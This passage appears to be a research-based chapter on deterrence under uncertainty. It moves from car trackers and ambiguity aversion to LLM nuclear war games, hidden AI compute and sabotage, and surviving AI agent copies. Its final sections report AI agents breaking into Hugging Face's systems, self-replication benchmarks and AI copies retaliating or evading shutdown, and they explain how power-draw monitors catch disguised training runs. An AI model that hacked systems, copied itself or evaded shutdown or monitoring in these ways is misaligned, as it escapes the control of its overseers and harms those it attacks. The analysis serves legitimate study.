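LoJack is a radio transmitter the size of a pack of cards, hidden in one of many places in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with about 60 per cent of all stolen cars, and the arrest rate was three times as high.

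Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, examined theft rates in 57 large American cities from 1981 to 1994. LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter used to trace stolen cars, reached different cities in different years, beginning in Massachusetts in 1986. This let them compare cities with and without it, controlling for the local economy, policing and the age of the population. Car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35 per cent in Newark and by almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. LoJack may not have caused all of these declines. In their more careful estimate, every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one car theft a year. Other crimes hardly changed, so a general fall in crime is an unlikely explanation.

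Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) notes in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* that only 1.5 to 2 per cent of cars in the areas studied had the device. In a city with 100,000 cars, 2 per cent coverage means 2,000 trackers, which on this estimate would prevent about 670 thefts a year, mostly of cars without trackers.

Even a 2 per cent chance of meeting a tracker can deter thieves, because one tracker can lead the police to a whole business. Many stolen cars go to "chop shops", workshops that take them apart for resale. A shop that handles 100 cars a year has an 87 per cent chance of receiving at least one with LoJack. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 such shops.

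A government planning a first strike takes its risk once, so a 2 per cent chance of retaliation remains 2 per cent. It may still be deterred, because it has much more to lose than a thief, but LoJack's success with a tiny hidden share of cars does not show that a tiny chance of retaliation would stop it. A city also has many thieves, and some of them are always close to giving up. Gonzalez-Navarro assumes that a thief steals a car if

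B(1 − P) − JP ≥ C

where B is what the chop shop pays, P the chance of getting caught, J the harm from going to jail and C the cost of the theft. If B is $1,000, C is $900 and J is equivalent to $4,000, the thief stops once P passes 2 per cent. Another thief with lower costs would carry on. A small extra risk can therefore reduce theft across a city, but a defender facing one determined enemy needs to deter that particular enemy. The formula also has no term for the cost of doing nothing, which the decision rule for attacks calls W. A thief who leaves a car alone loses nothing and can look for another.

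### When thieves know which cars have it

Ayres and Levitt contrast LoJack, a hidden car tracker, with barbed wire and deadbolt locks, which criminals can see and which may only send them to someone else's property. Researchers could test for this displacement in Mexico, because the public there knew which cars had LoJack. Ford installed it in new cars of certain models in certain states, and from 2002 its dealers advertised which models had it. The trackers were still hidden, but thieves could avoid them by avoiding those models.

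The published version of Gonzalez-Navarro's study, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for cars equipped with LoJack fell by 48 per cent. About 18 per cent of the prevented thefts moved to the same models in states without LoJack. His 2008 draft had put the fall at 55 per cent and concluded that most of the prevented thefts had moved, so the estimate of how many moved depends a good deal on the analysis. Both versions are consistent with known protection deterring theft of the cars that have it.

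The Mexican data also bear on whether doubt can replace numbers. Every equipped car came with a year's service, after which the owner had to pay. Coverage fell from 100 per cent of new cars to 40 per cent of three-year-old ones, yet in the draft Gonzalez-Navarro found roughly the same reduction in theft and inferred that coverage below 40 per cent might have deterred thieves just as well. That is plausible, but thieves may not have known that many owners had stopped paying. If so, the extra deterrence depended on a mistaken belief and could have ended as soon as they found out.

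Displacement matters less in a disarming strike because the attacker, unlike a thief who can take an easier car, has to hit even the best-protected weapons. If it can see which those are, it will send more warheads at them.

### Ellsberg's urns

The trackers show what happens when people don't know where the danger is but may have a fair idea of how common it is. People may also not know how great the danger is, which economists call *ambiguity*. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes an account of it by the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth. One urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and another contains 50 of each. Most people have no preference between red and black in either urn, but would rather bet on the second urn, whatever the colour.

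No single set of probabilities can explain this. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the known urn seems to think that red has less than a 50 per cent chance in the unknown one. If they also prefer the known urn for black, they seem to think the same of black, although one of the two must come up. This preference for known odds is called *ambiguity aversion*, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that a large experimental literature has documented it.

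Einhorn and Hogarth explained it by supposing that people start with a best guess p and then imagine how far out it might be. The figure they act on is

S(p) = p + θ(1 − p − p^β)

Here θ is how vague the risk seems, and β determines whether people give more weight to values above or below their best guess. With θ at 0.2 and β at 0.5, a best guess of 50 per cent becomes about 46 per cent for each colour, which produces Ellsberg's result.

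The formula can also show why vagueness may strengthen or weaken a threat. Suppose the ball decides whether someone is punished, and a cautious person gives more weight to the higher values, with β at 2. A vague 5 per cent chance of punishment then feels like 24 per cent, because the true risk has much more room to be higher than lower. A vague 80 per cent feels like 71 per cent, because the true risk has more room to be lower. The effect reverses at about 62 per cent. An attacker that would accept any risk up to 20 per cent would therefore be deterred by a vague risk of 5 per cent but not by a known one. One that would accept up to 75 per cent would be deterred by a known risk of 80 per cent but not by a vague one.

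### Vague risks of arrest

In *On ambiguity in perceptions of risk* (2011), the criminologists Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues used offenders' own estimates of their chance of getting caught to test whether vague risks deter more than exact ones. They found some evidence that a vague risk deterred certain crimes more than an equally large but more exact one when offenders thought the risk was low, and that the effect reversed when they thought it was high. Casey and Scholz found the same reversal in 1991 in experiments on tax decisions, where people faced either a stated chance of detection or a vague one.

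The tax experiments are better evidence of cause than the offender studies, because the experimenters chose who received the vague information. Offenders with vague ideas about their risk of arrest may differ from others in ways that also affect how much crime they commit. But the offenders were thinking about real crimes and punishments. The two kinds of study agree, which is encouraging.

Other laboratory evidence gives less support to the idea that doubt deters. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) cites a 2018 study by Kocher and colleagues that varied the likelihoods and whether people stood to gain or lose. Ambiguity aversion was not universal, and may hold only for gains with a moderate to high likelihood. Since a threat concerns a loss, vagueness may not make it more frightening. But an attacker could see the same attack as a 5 per cent chance of disaster or a 95 per cent chance of success.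 Kocher's results suggest that an attacker who thinks of it as a likely success would dislike vagueness, and Loughran's suggest the same for one who thinks of it as an unlikely punishment. How advisers describe the odds may therefore matter as much as how vague the odds are.

If the reversal applies to governments, secrecy suits a weak force much better than a strong one. A state that could probably retaliate should tell its enemies so, as advocates of disclosure in Israel argue. Disclosure matters most against an attacker willing to accept a high chance of retaliation, usually because it is terrified of waiting.

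### An attacker has no urn with known odds

In Ellsberg's experiment, anyone who dislikes the unknown urn can choose the known one. A government considering a preventive attack has no such option, because it can't be sure what will happen if it waits. With the same θ and β as before, suppose that retaliation and a later enemy attack would each mean a loss of 100 for the government, and that safety is all it could gain from striking.

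| What is vague | Expected cost of striking (5% chance of retaliation) | Expected cost of waiting (3% chance of a later attack) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither risk | 5 | 3 | Wait |
| Only retaliation | 24 | 3 | Wait |
| Only the later attack | 5 | 22 | Strike |
| Both risks | 24 | 22 | Wait |

As with China's build-up, secrecy that protects weapons may also make their owner's future behaviour more frightening, a problem that car owners don't have.

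Governments also know much more than thieves or students. A thief cannot tell whether a parked car has a tracker, but an intelligence service can search for years, and its government can choose to strike when it knows most. The uncertainty that matters is what remains at that point. Government staff may also turn vague risks into figures that seem exact, like General Taylor's 90 per cent estimate for Cuba, which left out the missiles nobody had found.

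The experiments therefore give some reason to expect that a small, vague risk of retaliation will deter better than an equally small known one. They can't show how much better it would deter a president or a general secretary, who must make a single irreversible choice without practice.

### Automated threats and language models

Experiments closer to nuclear crises mostly study uncertainty about whether surviving weapons would be used, rather than whether any would survive. A 2025 survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. This supports Schelling's argument that a threat is easier to believe when its maker can't easily back down.

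Researchers have also begun to put language models in charge of imaginary countries, because models can play many crises cheaply and governments may use them as advisers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. After 268 nuclear-level actions (threats as well as actual use), opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, and none ever made a concession.

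These results are weak evidence about first-strike uncertainty, because the game did not vary how much of a force would survive. Even an all-out nuclear exchange removed only about 18 per cent of a side's nuclear forces in one turn, before adjusting for relative strength, so neither side could disarm the other. The 25 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents stepped down when nobody had threatened them.

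One of Payne's scenarios shows how differently models can handle uncertainty when waiting looks dangerous. The models were told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of one game. In another game, Claude noted "significant gaps" in the intelligence it was given, started with a full pullback and eventually won. Only Claude treated the weak evidence as a reason to hold back. The models' doubts concerned the enemy's intentions, so this is evidence about W and not about hidden weapons.

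In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one country has nuclear weapons and the other cannot retaliate. Some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, so something besides the risk of retaliation clearly affects their choices. *Age of LLM* (2026) first described frequent nuclear launches in its war game as a failure of deterrence, then withdrew that description because launches in the game are resolved secretly. The instructions also ranked destroying the enemy's base above making peace.

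Models may also be poor substitutes for people in experiments on ambiguity. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered them a version of Ellsberg's choice, with 25 red and 25 black balls in one urn and an unknown mixture in the other. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people usually do. A crisis game played by such models might therefore greatly overstate the deterrent value of uncertainty. Models can also answer the same question inconsistently. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put each question to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions.

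A small change to a game like Payne's would test first-strike uncertainty directly. Experimenters could tell half the players that a disarming strike carries a 10 per cent chance of retaliation, and the other half that the chance is between 0 and 20 per cent. Running the game with both people and models would also show whether models are useful substitutes for human players.

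## Hidden computing capacity in national AI projects

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter a rival from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage its project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the scheme *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Like a nuclear attacker planning a disarming strike, a saboteur has to find its targets and can't be sure what will survive.

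### Sabotage as a threat

The proposal is based on two expected dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. A state with sole control of it could soon develop weapons that its rivals could not resist, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. On this reasoning, rivals would act in either case before the project succeeded. They might begin by secretly disrupting training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to start such a project.

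In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, because the saboteur acts first, as the United States has against Iran's nuclear programme. Their main red line is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and so design their own successors.

Without retaliation, the threat is only as strong as the damage that sabotage would do. If the saboteur destroys every data centre it knows about and the rival has others, the work continues more slowly. The saboteur also needs to know which computers are doing the dangerous research, since destroying those that serve ordinary customers would cause great anger without delaying the research much. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.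 *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that such plans assume that outsiders can detect some stage of progress, and that stopping a project at that stage would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

### Finding a large data centre

The biggest sites are easy to find. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The group's database *AI data centers*, compiled from satellite images and building permits, shows that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

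Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of a hidden AI site in overhead imagery. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure sites in H100-equivalents, the hardware needed to match one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat, usually with large chillers or rows of cooling towers. These are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

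Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide them. They rely on Joshua Clymer's classifier for satellite images, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that this is a small test, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

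Electricity records can reveal a load that stays high day and night, but a hostile state is unlikely to hand them over, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A state might also generate the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Computing per watt is growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continues, the same computing will need only 10 megawatts in five and a half years.

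People and purchases are harder to disguise than data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends examining the records of companies that supply specialised data centre equipment, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites. Satellites might miss a project that a developer had split among small clusters, but whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose it. However, each small site would employ fewer potential whistleblowers.

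A state could also hide a project inside a known data centre by claiming that the computers are doing something else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether monitors could recognise training from fluctuations in the power draw. The test caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result, so a 12-month project would take about 23 months. Monitors would need access to the power readings to use this method.

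Inspecting buildings doesn't reveal all of a country's AI capability. A model's *weights*, the file of learned numbers from which anyone with suitable computers can run it, may survive as a copy elsewhere or already be in a spy's hands. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Research insight is even harder to see. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. R1 had needed considerably less money and infrastructure than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms, so anyone who judged DeepSeek by its buildings would have underestimated it.

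### How much could be hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that actively concealed a site might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. They also calculate a rough upper limit from chip production. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten assume that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This limit is very loose, because a million H100s in one place would need about 1,300 megawatts, more than Colossus 2, and chips missing from a list of owners may be in ordinary data centres.

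Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3 per cent of the world's stock. If the highest figure were right, most of China's AI computing capacity would have been smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds some evidence of smuggling in trade statistics. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. These figures show how little outsiders know about the size of China's stock, but smuggled chips are not necessarily at secret sites.

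Another method is to add up the computing power that China's known services would need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assigns 45,000 H100-equivalents to a miscellaneous group that includes government surveillance and military-related uses. The article describes this number as its least certain, because military AI leaves essentially no public trace.

These estimates all concern size, and it is much harder to judge how long a site could stay hidden. A secret site that took two years to build and then ran a 12-month project would have to escape notice for three years. Putting it underwater might make cooling easier to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers heat, sound and images as ways to find such sites, and says that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable they were.

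### What surviving capacity is worth

Suppose a project needs 12 months with all its computers, and its progress is proportional to computing power. If sabotage at the start leaves 20 per cent of the capacity, the project takes 60 months, compared with 24 months if half the capacity is left. An attacker that doesn't know how much capacity is hidden can't tell whether sabotage would delay the project by four years or one.

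More generally, if the attacker strikes after m months and a share s of the capacity survives, along with the work already done, the delay in months is

(12 − m)(1/s − 1)

| Capacity that survives | Project length after an attack at the start | Delay from an attack at the start | Delay from an attack after 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 20% | 60 months | 48 months | 12 months |
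| 12.5% | 96 months | 84 months | 21 months |

Suppose that an attack is worth the political and military consequences only if it delays the victim's project by more than 30 months on average. An attacker should strike at the start if it knows that 20 per cent of the computing capacity will survive, but not if it knows that 50 per cent will. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it expects an average delay of exactly 30 months, so it has no reason to attack. This is deterrence by denial, which works even if the victim cannot retaliate.

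With today's sites, the defender would struggle to hide enough computing capacity to protect its project. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a site the size of Colossus 2 could power about 700,000 H100s. A secret site with 100,000 more would hold 12.5 per cent of the total, so destroying the visible site would still delay the project by seven years. To keep 20 per cent, the defender would need 175,000 hidden chips, or 17 to 18 sites of 10,000 each. To keep 50 per cent, it would have to hide as many chips as it showed. On current estimates, hidden computing offers a leading project little protection, though it could matter more for projects that are smaller or need less computing.

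Better algorithms make surviving capacity more valuable. If they doubled the useful output of each chip every year, a project that needed 12 months at full capacity would take 12 log₂(1 + 1/s) months after an attack at the start that left a fraction s of its capacity. It would take 19 months with half the capacity and 31 with a fifth, compared with 24 and 60 if the algorithms didn't improve. An attack would delay the project by at most 19 months, so the attacker would hold back in both cases. But this assumes that researchers keep improving their algorithms as quickly with far fewer computers for experiments, which seems optimistic.

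### Why hiding can bring an attack sooner

By the same arithmetic, suspected hidden capacity could provoke an attack. An attacker that needs more than 30 months' delay and expects 12.5 per cent of the capacity to survive can wait until nearly eight months into the project. If it expects 20 per cent to survive, it has to act within four and a half months. If it expects 50 per cent, it has no reason to attack. A modest hidden reserve can therefore make an attack come earlier, while a large one prevents it. A state that is still building its reserve is in the most danger, because its rival can see that waiting will make sabotage less effective.

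Arnold describes a worse spiral. Each government may reason that the other will attack if it believes its rival's project is close to success, and so decide to attack first. He also expects false alarms. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a leap towards superintelligence.

Hiding computers can also widen an attack. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND lists chip factories, power stations, researchers and investors among the possible targets, along with data centres. A government that couldn't find the hidden computers might attack the power grid or the people instead. It might also bomb the wrong buildings. Suppose its analysts examine 1,000 data centres, five of which belong to a secret project. If they recognise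 all five but wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the others, they will have about 55 targets, about 50 of them unconnected to the project.

Concealment also affects how a rival judges the owner's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state hardened its project and refused demands for transparency, other states would have ample confirmation that it was belligerent. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it no longer hoped to disrupt or steal its rivals' work. In the decision rule, hidden computing lowers G, the gain from striking, but it can raise W, the harm expected from leaving the target alone, as worst-case estimates of China's arsenal did. If a government believes superintelligence would let its rival dominate it permanently, W may be so large that even a one-year delay seems worth a war.

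### The dispute over sabotage

RAND responded quickly to the proposal with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published on March 13, 2025, in which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their objections that there is no obvious threshold for an attack and that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Another objection is that each government would study the other's research with near-paranoid intensity, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

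They also argued that sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. This is a good objection when losing the project is the only penalty. If part of the capacity might survive sabotage, the state has even more reason to try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still steer a determined rival away from its most dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. That is a smaller benefit than preventing the attempt, and protecting the project may mean hiding it.

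Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and researchers may work in concealed or scattered data centres. The effects of even a successful attack might not last, since the victim could rebuild or move the training elsewhere. They suggest that the United States could instead harden its AI projects, threaten massive retaliation and make it hard for an enemy to judge how advanced the projects are and where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Their alternative resembles first-strike uncertainty, but adds the threat of retaliation.

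Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that leading AI projects are very exposed today, because the data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and security at most companies is lax. The evidence on satellite detection supports their claim about the buildings. Arnold fears that a breakthrough might come before anyone noticed, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Even a year may not be enough, since an attack after nine months would gain only a quarter of the delay that an attack at the start would. Arnold's point about DeepSeek is also hard to answer, because a government can watch every large building in a rival country and still not know what researchers there have discovered.

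Hendrycks and Khoja accept some uncertainty, since they think vague red lines can deter. For example, nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring an American nuclear response. But they want doubt about when sabotage would come, not about what it would destroy. Their scheme needs each side's projects to stay visible and vulnerable, which a state relying on hidden capacity would try to prevent.

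Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and protect their own by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. He argues that this is closer to what really kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither side could carry out a successful first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to make the American AI industry more resilient without trying to limit the pace of progress. But Mazarr also wants the best possible intelligence about China's programme, and if both countries hid their work well, neither would have good intelligence about the other's. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Mueller's chapter, considers the main danger to be a long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives. Mazarr's plan is much safer if, as he argues, superintelligence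 will come in many small and uneven steps, so that no single secret will be decisive.

### Disclosing capacity without locations

A state might try to reassure its rivals by publishing how much computing it has while keeping some of the locations secret. China has taken a small step in this direction. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites figures from the 2025 China Computing Power Conference that put the country's AI capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). That is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders would struggle to check this total, because estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million.

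Researchers have suggested going much further. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals for verifying an international agreement, though none of the proposals binds any government. One, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would monitor any cluster bigger than 16 H100 chips. Satellites can reliably find only sites about 600 times that size or larger, so such an agreement would depend on honest declarations and on tracking every new chip from the factory.

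The MX plan would have let Soviet satellites count the missiles without learning which shelters held them. Computers are harder to check this way because their number matters less than what they are being used for. Most of the proposals call for inspectors inside the data centres, who would learn where the computers were. Devices built into the chips might eventually report how the chips are used without revealing where they are, but Koopmanschap and Barten regard the technical details as unfinished. Until such devices work, a state that wants others to verify its AI projects will have to reveal much of what a saboteur would need to know.

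## Uncertainty about how many AI copies would survive

An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, can run as hundreds of copies in different data centres. A rival AI system, or the people behind it, might want to disable such an agent without knowing how many copies there are or where they run. They might exploit a flaw in its software, close the accounts it uses, or get cloud companies to switch off the machines. A saboteur worries about a secret data centre because research could continue there. Surviving copies of an agent might also retaliate, for instance by attacking the rival's computers.

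Nobody has fought a conflict like this, and the evidence on AI mostly concerns whether models can copy themselves, so applying the nuclear arguments to copies is inference. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

### What the survivors would need

A missile in a shelter has its own fuel, guidance and warhead, but a surviving AI copy depends on other people for nearly everything. It needs the model's weights, computers that can run them, access to its target, and usually money to pay for the computers. *RepliBench*, which tests whether AI agents can replicate themselves, covers much the same needs: obtaining resources and weights, getting copies to run on new computers, and keeping them running for long periods. An attacker that can freeze the account paying for the computers may not have to find the copies.

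The weights are the easiest part to protect, because the owner can store the file on a disconnected drive. If the file survives, the owner can buy or rent new computers and start again, so an attack that stops every running copy only interrupts the agent's work. That lowers G, the attacker's gain from striking, even if no copy can retaliate.

Retaliation also requires knowing whom to hit. When copies stop running, the survivors may at first be unable to tell an attack from a power failure. An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how long identifying an attacker can take. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data.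 An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on July 20 it connected them with the intrusion by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials OpenAI had found, and both companies had found the same outside account in their investigations.

Identifying the source therefore took nine days from the start of the intrusion, even though both companies had their own records and were willing to share evidence. Scattered copies under attack would probably have neither advantage. The agent's owner might identify the attacker and respond with lawsuits, sanctions or weapons, but the attacker would then fear the owner, and the number of surviving copies would hardly matter.

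The survivors must also have a reason to retaliate. Two copies with the same weights may be doing unrelated jobs for different customers. A copy that answers questions for a bank has no instructions to avenge one that was writing software for an army, and may have no information about the attack. An attacker that counts every running copy of a popular model would greatly overestimate the force that might oppose it.

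The chances of meeting these conditions multiply, as with Wohlstetter's hurdles for a bomber force. Suppose that many copies are certain to survive, but they have only a 50 per cent chance of keeping usable computers and accounts, a 40 per cent chance of identifying the right attacker, and a 30 per cent chance of doing serious damage before someone shuts them down. If these chances are independent, the chance of damaging retaliation, p, is 6 per cent.

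### A thousand copies with a small chance each

If an agent has 1,000 copies and each independently survives an attack with probability 0.05, the chance of losing all of them is 0.95^1000, so at least one is practically certain to survive. On average, 50 survive. But if retaliation needs 100 copies working together, the chance that enough survive is less than one in ten billion.

| Chance that each copy survives | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that at least 100 survive |
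|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | almost 100% | less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 8% | 80 | almost 100% | about 1% |
| 10% | 100 | almost 100% | about 50% |
| 12% | 120 | almost 100% | about 98% |

A nuclear attacker has to worry about even one surviving warhead, because it can destroy a city. One surviving AI copy may do little damage, so under the decision rule an attacker can be sure that some copies will survive and still gain by striking. Suppose each surviving copy does damage of 0.05, the gain from striking, G, is 5, and the loss from leaving the agent alone, W, is 0. Fifty survivors would do damage of 2.5, which is less than G. The attack would be a mistake only if more than 100 copies survived on average.

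A single copy that already controlled a power grid might do more harm than a thousand copies without that control, and an attacker would have to treat it much like a warhead. The important quantity is *capacity*, meaning what the surviving copies could do with the computing power, access and money left to them, and the number of copies is a poor measure of it.

The table also shows that an attacker that knew the survival rate could closely predict how many of a large number of independent copies would survive. If each copy has a 5 per cent chance, between 37 and 63 survive about 95 per cent of the time. The attacker could not predict the survival of a handful of missiles as closely. Any real uncertainty about the copies must have another source, such as not knowing the survival rate. If the attacker thinks that rates of 5 and 12 per cent are equally likely, it faces about a 49 per cent chance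 that at least 100 copies survive. It might also be unsure how many copies there were originally, or how many are enough to do serious harm.

### Shared weights, providers and flaws

Missiles that share a hiding method probably don't survive or fail independently of one another, and copies of one model are even less likely to. An input that makes one copy malfunction will probably have the same effect on others with the same weights. If all the copies run on one company's computers, that company can stop them all at once, perhaps under a court order. The copies may also use the same software to connect to the outside world, so one flaw in it would expose them all.

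Suppose the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of finding a weakness that stops every copy at once, and that otherwise a quarter of the copies survive. The average number of survivors is still 50. But the chance that at least one survives falls from near certainty to 20 per cent, while the chance that at least 100 survive rises from almost nothing to 20 per cent.

With 20 hidden missiles, a shared leak made a disarming strike far more likely to succeed. Here a shared weakness makes retaliation more likely, because too few copies survive on average to retaliate, and only an unusually large number of survivors would be enough. If losses were independent, the force could almost never retaliate. With the shared weakness, an attacker that strikes without knowing whether it has found the weakness would face a 20 per cent chance of retaliation.

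The defender can't rely on this, because the attacker may test for the weakness before it strikes. If a model's weights are public, anyone can study it in private. An attacker that knows it can stop every copy has no survivors to fear, and in this example that happens four times out of five.

Spreading the copies among different providers helps against some shared weaknesses. Suppose the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of getting any given provider to shut down the agent. With one provider, copies survive 10 per cent of the time. If the owner divides them equally among four providers whose decisions are independent, at least one group of 250 survives 34 per cent of the time. But all four groups have the same weights. If there is also an even chance that the attacker has found a flaw in the model itself, the figure falls to 17 per cent. Only a mixture of different models would protect against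 that flaw, and the owner would have to maintain each one.

### Whether a few survivors could multiply

Unlike a surviving missile, a surviving AI copy might be able to make more copies of itself. Fifty survivors would reach 100 by doubling once, and a single survivor would need fewer than seven doublings. If copies could do this reliably, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them, as in the nuclear case. How far current models can replicate themselves therefore matters for deterrence, although researchers study it for other reasons.

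The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows that on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The institute still considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". Its tests are simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time.

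Models did best at early steps such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to get copies running on new computers and to keep their access, the steps survivors of an attack would depend on most. The institute also found no evidence that any model had tried to replicate itself without being told to. *SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, also reported significant obstacles to persistent copies, including trouble retaining context.

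A newer experiment combined several of the steps. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes tests by Palisade Research, an American group, in which models broke into other computers and started working copies there. After a single instruction, a small version of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, spread across four computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It produced a working copy in 33 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, but it was installing Qwen rather than copying itself, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

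The researchers told the models what to do and deliberately made the target computers vulnerable, so the experiment shows that the whole sequence is possible, but not how often it would work elsewhere. The success rate matters because a group of copies grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one lasting successor before someone shuts it down. At a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy would need time for more than three attempts. If ordinary defences reduced the rate to 1 per cent, it would need time for more than 100, while the attacker was already searching for it.

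METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reached a similar conclusion in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments at that time but could not make them highly robust. METR expects such deployments to become harder to remove as models improve. The institute's figures from summer 2025 probably also understate what the newest models can do.

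For now, an attacker has little reason to fear that a few isolated surviving AI copies will rebuild by themselves. It has more to fear from surviving copies whose owner can buy them new computers. That owner might well be a criminal group. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about cybercriminals using such agents than about AI systems acting on their own.

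### What an attacker could find out

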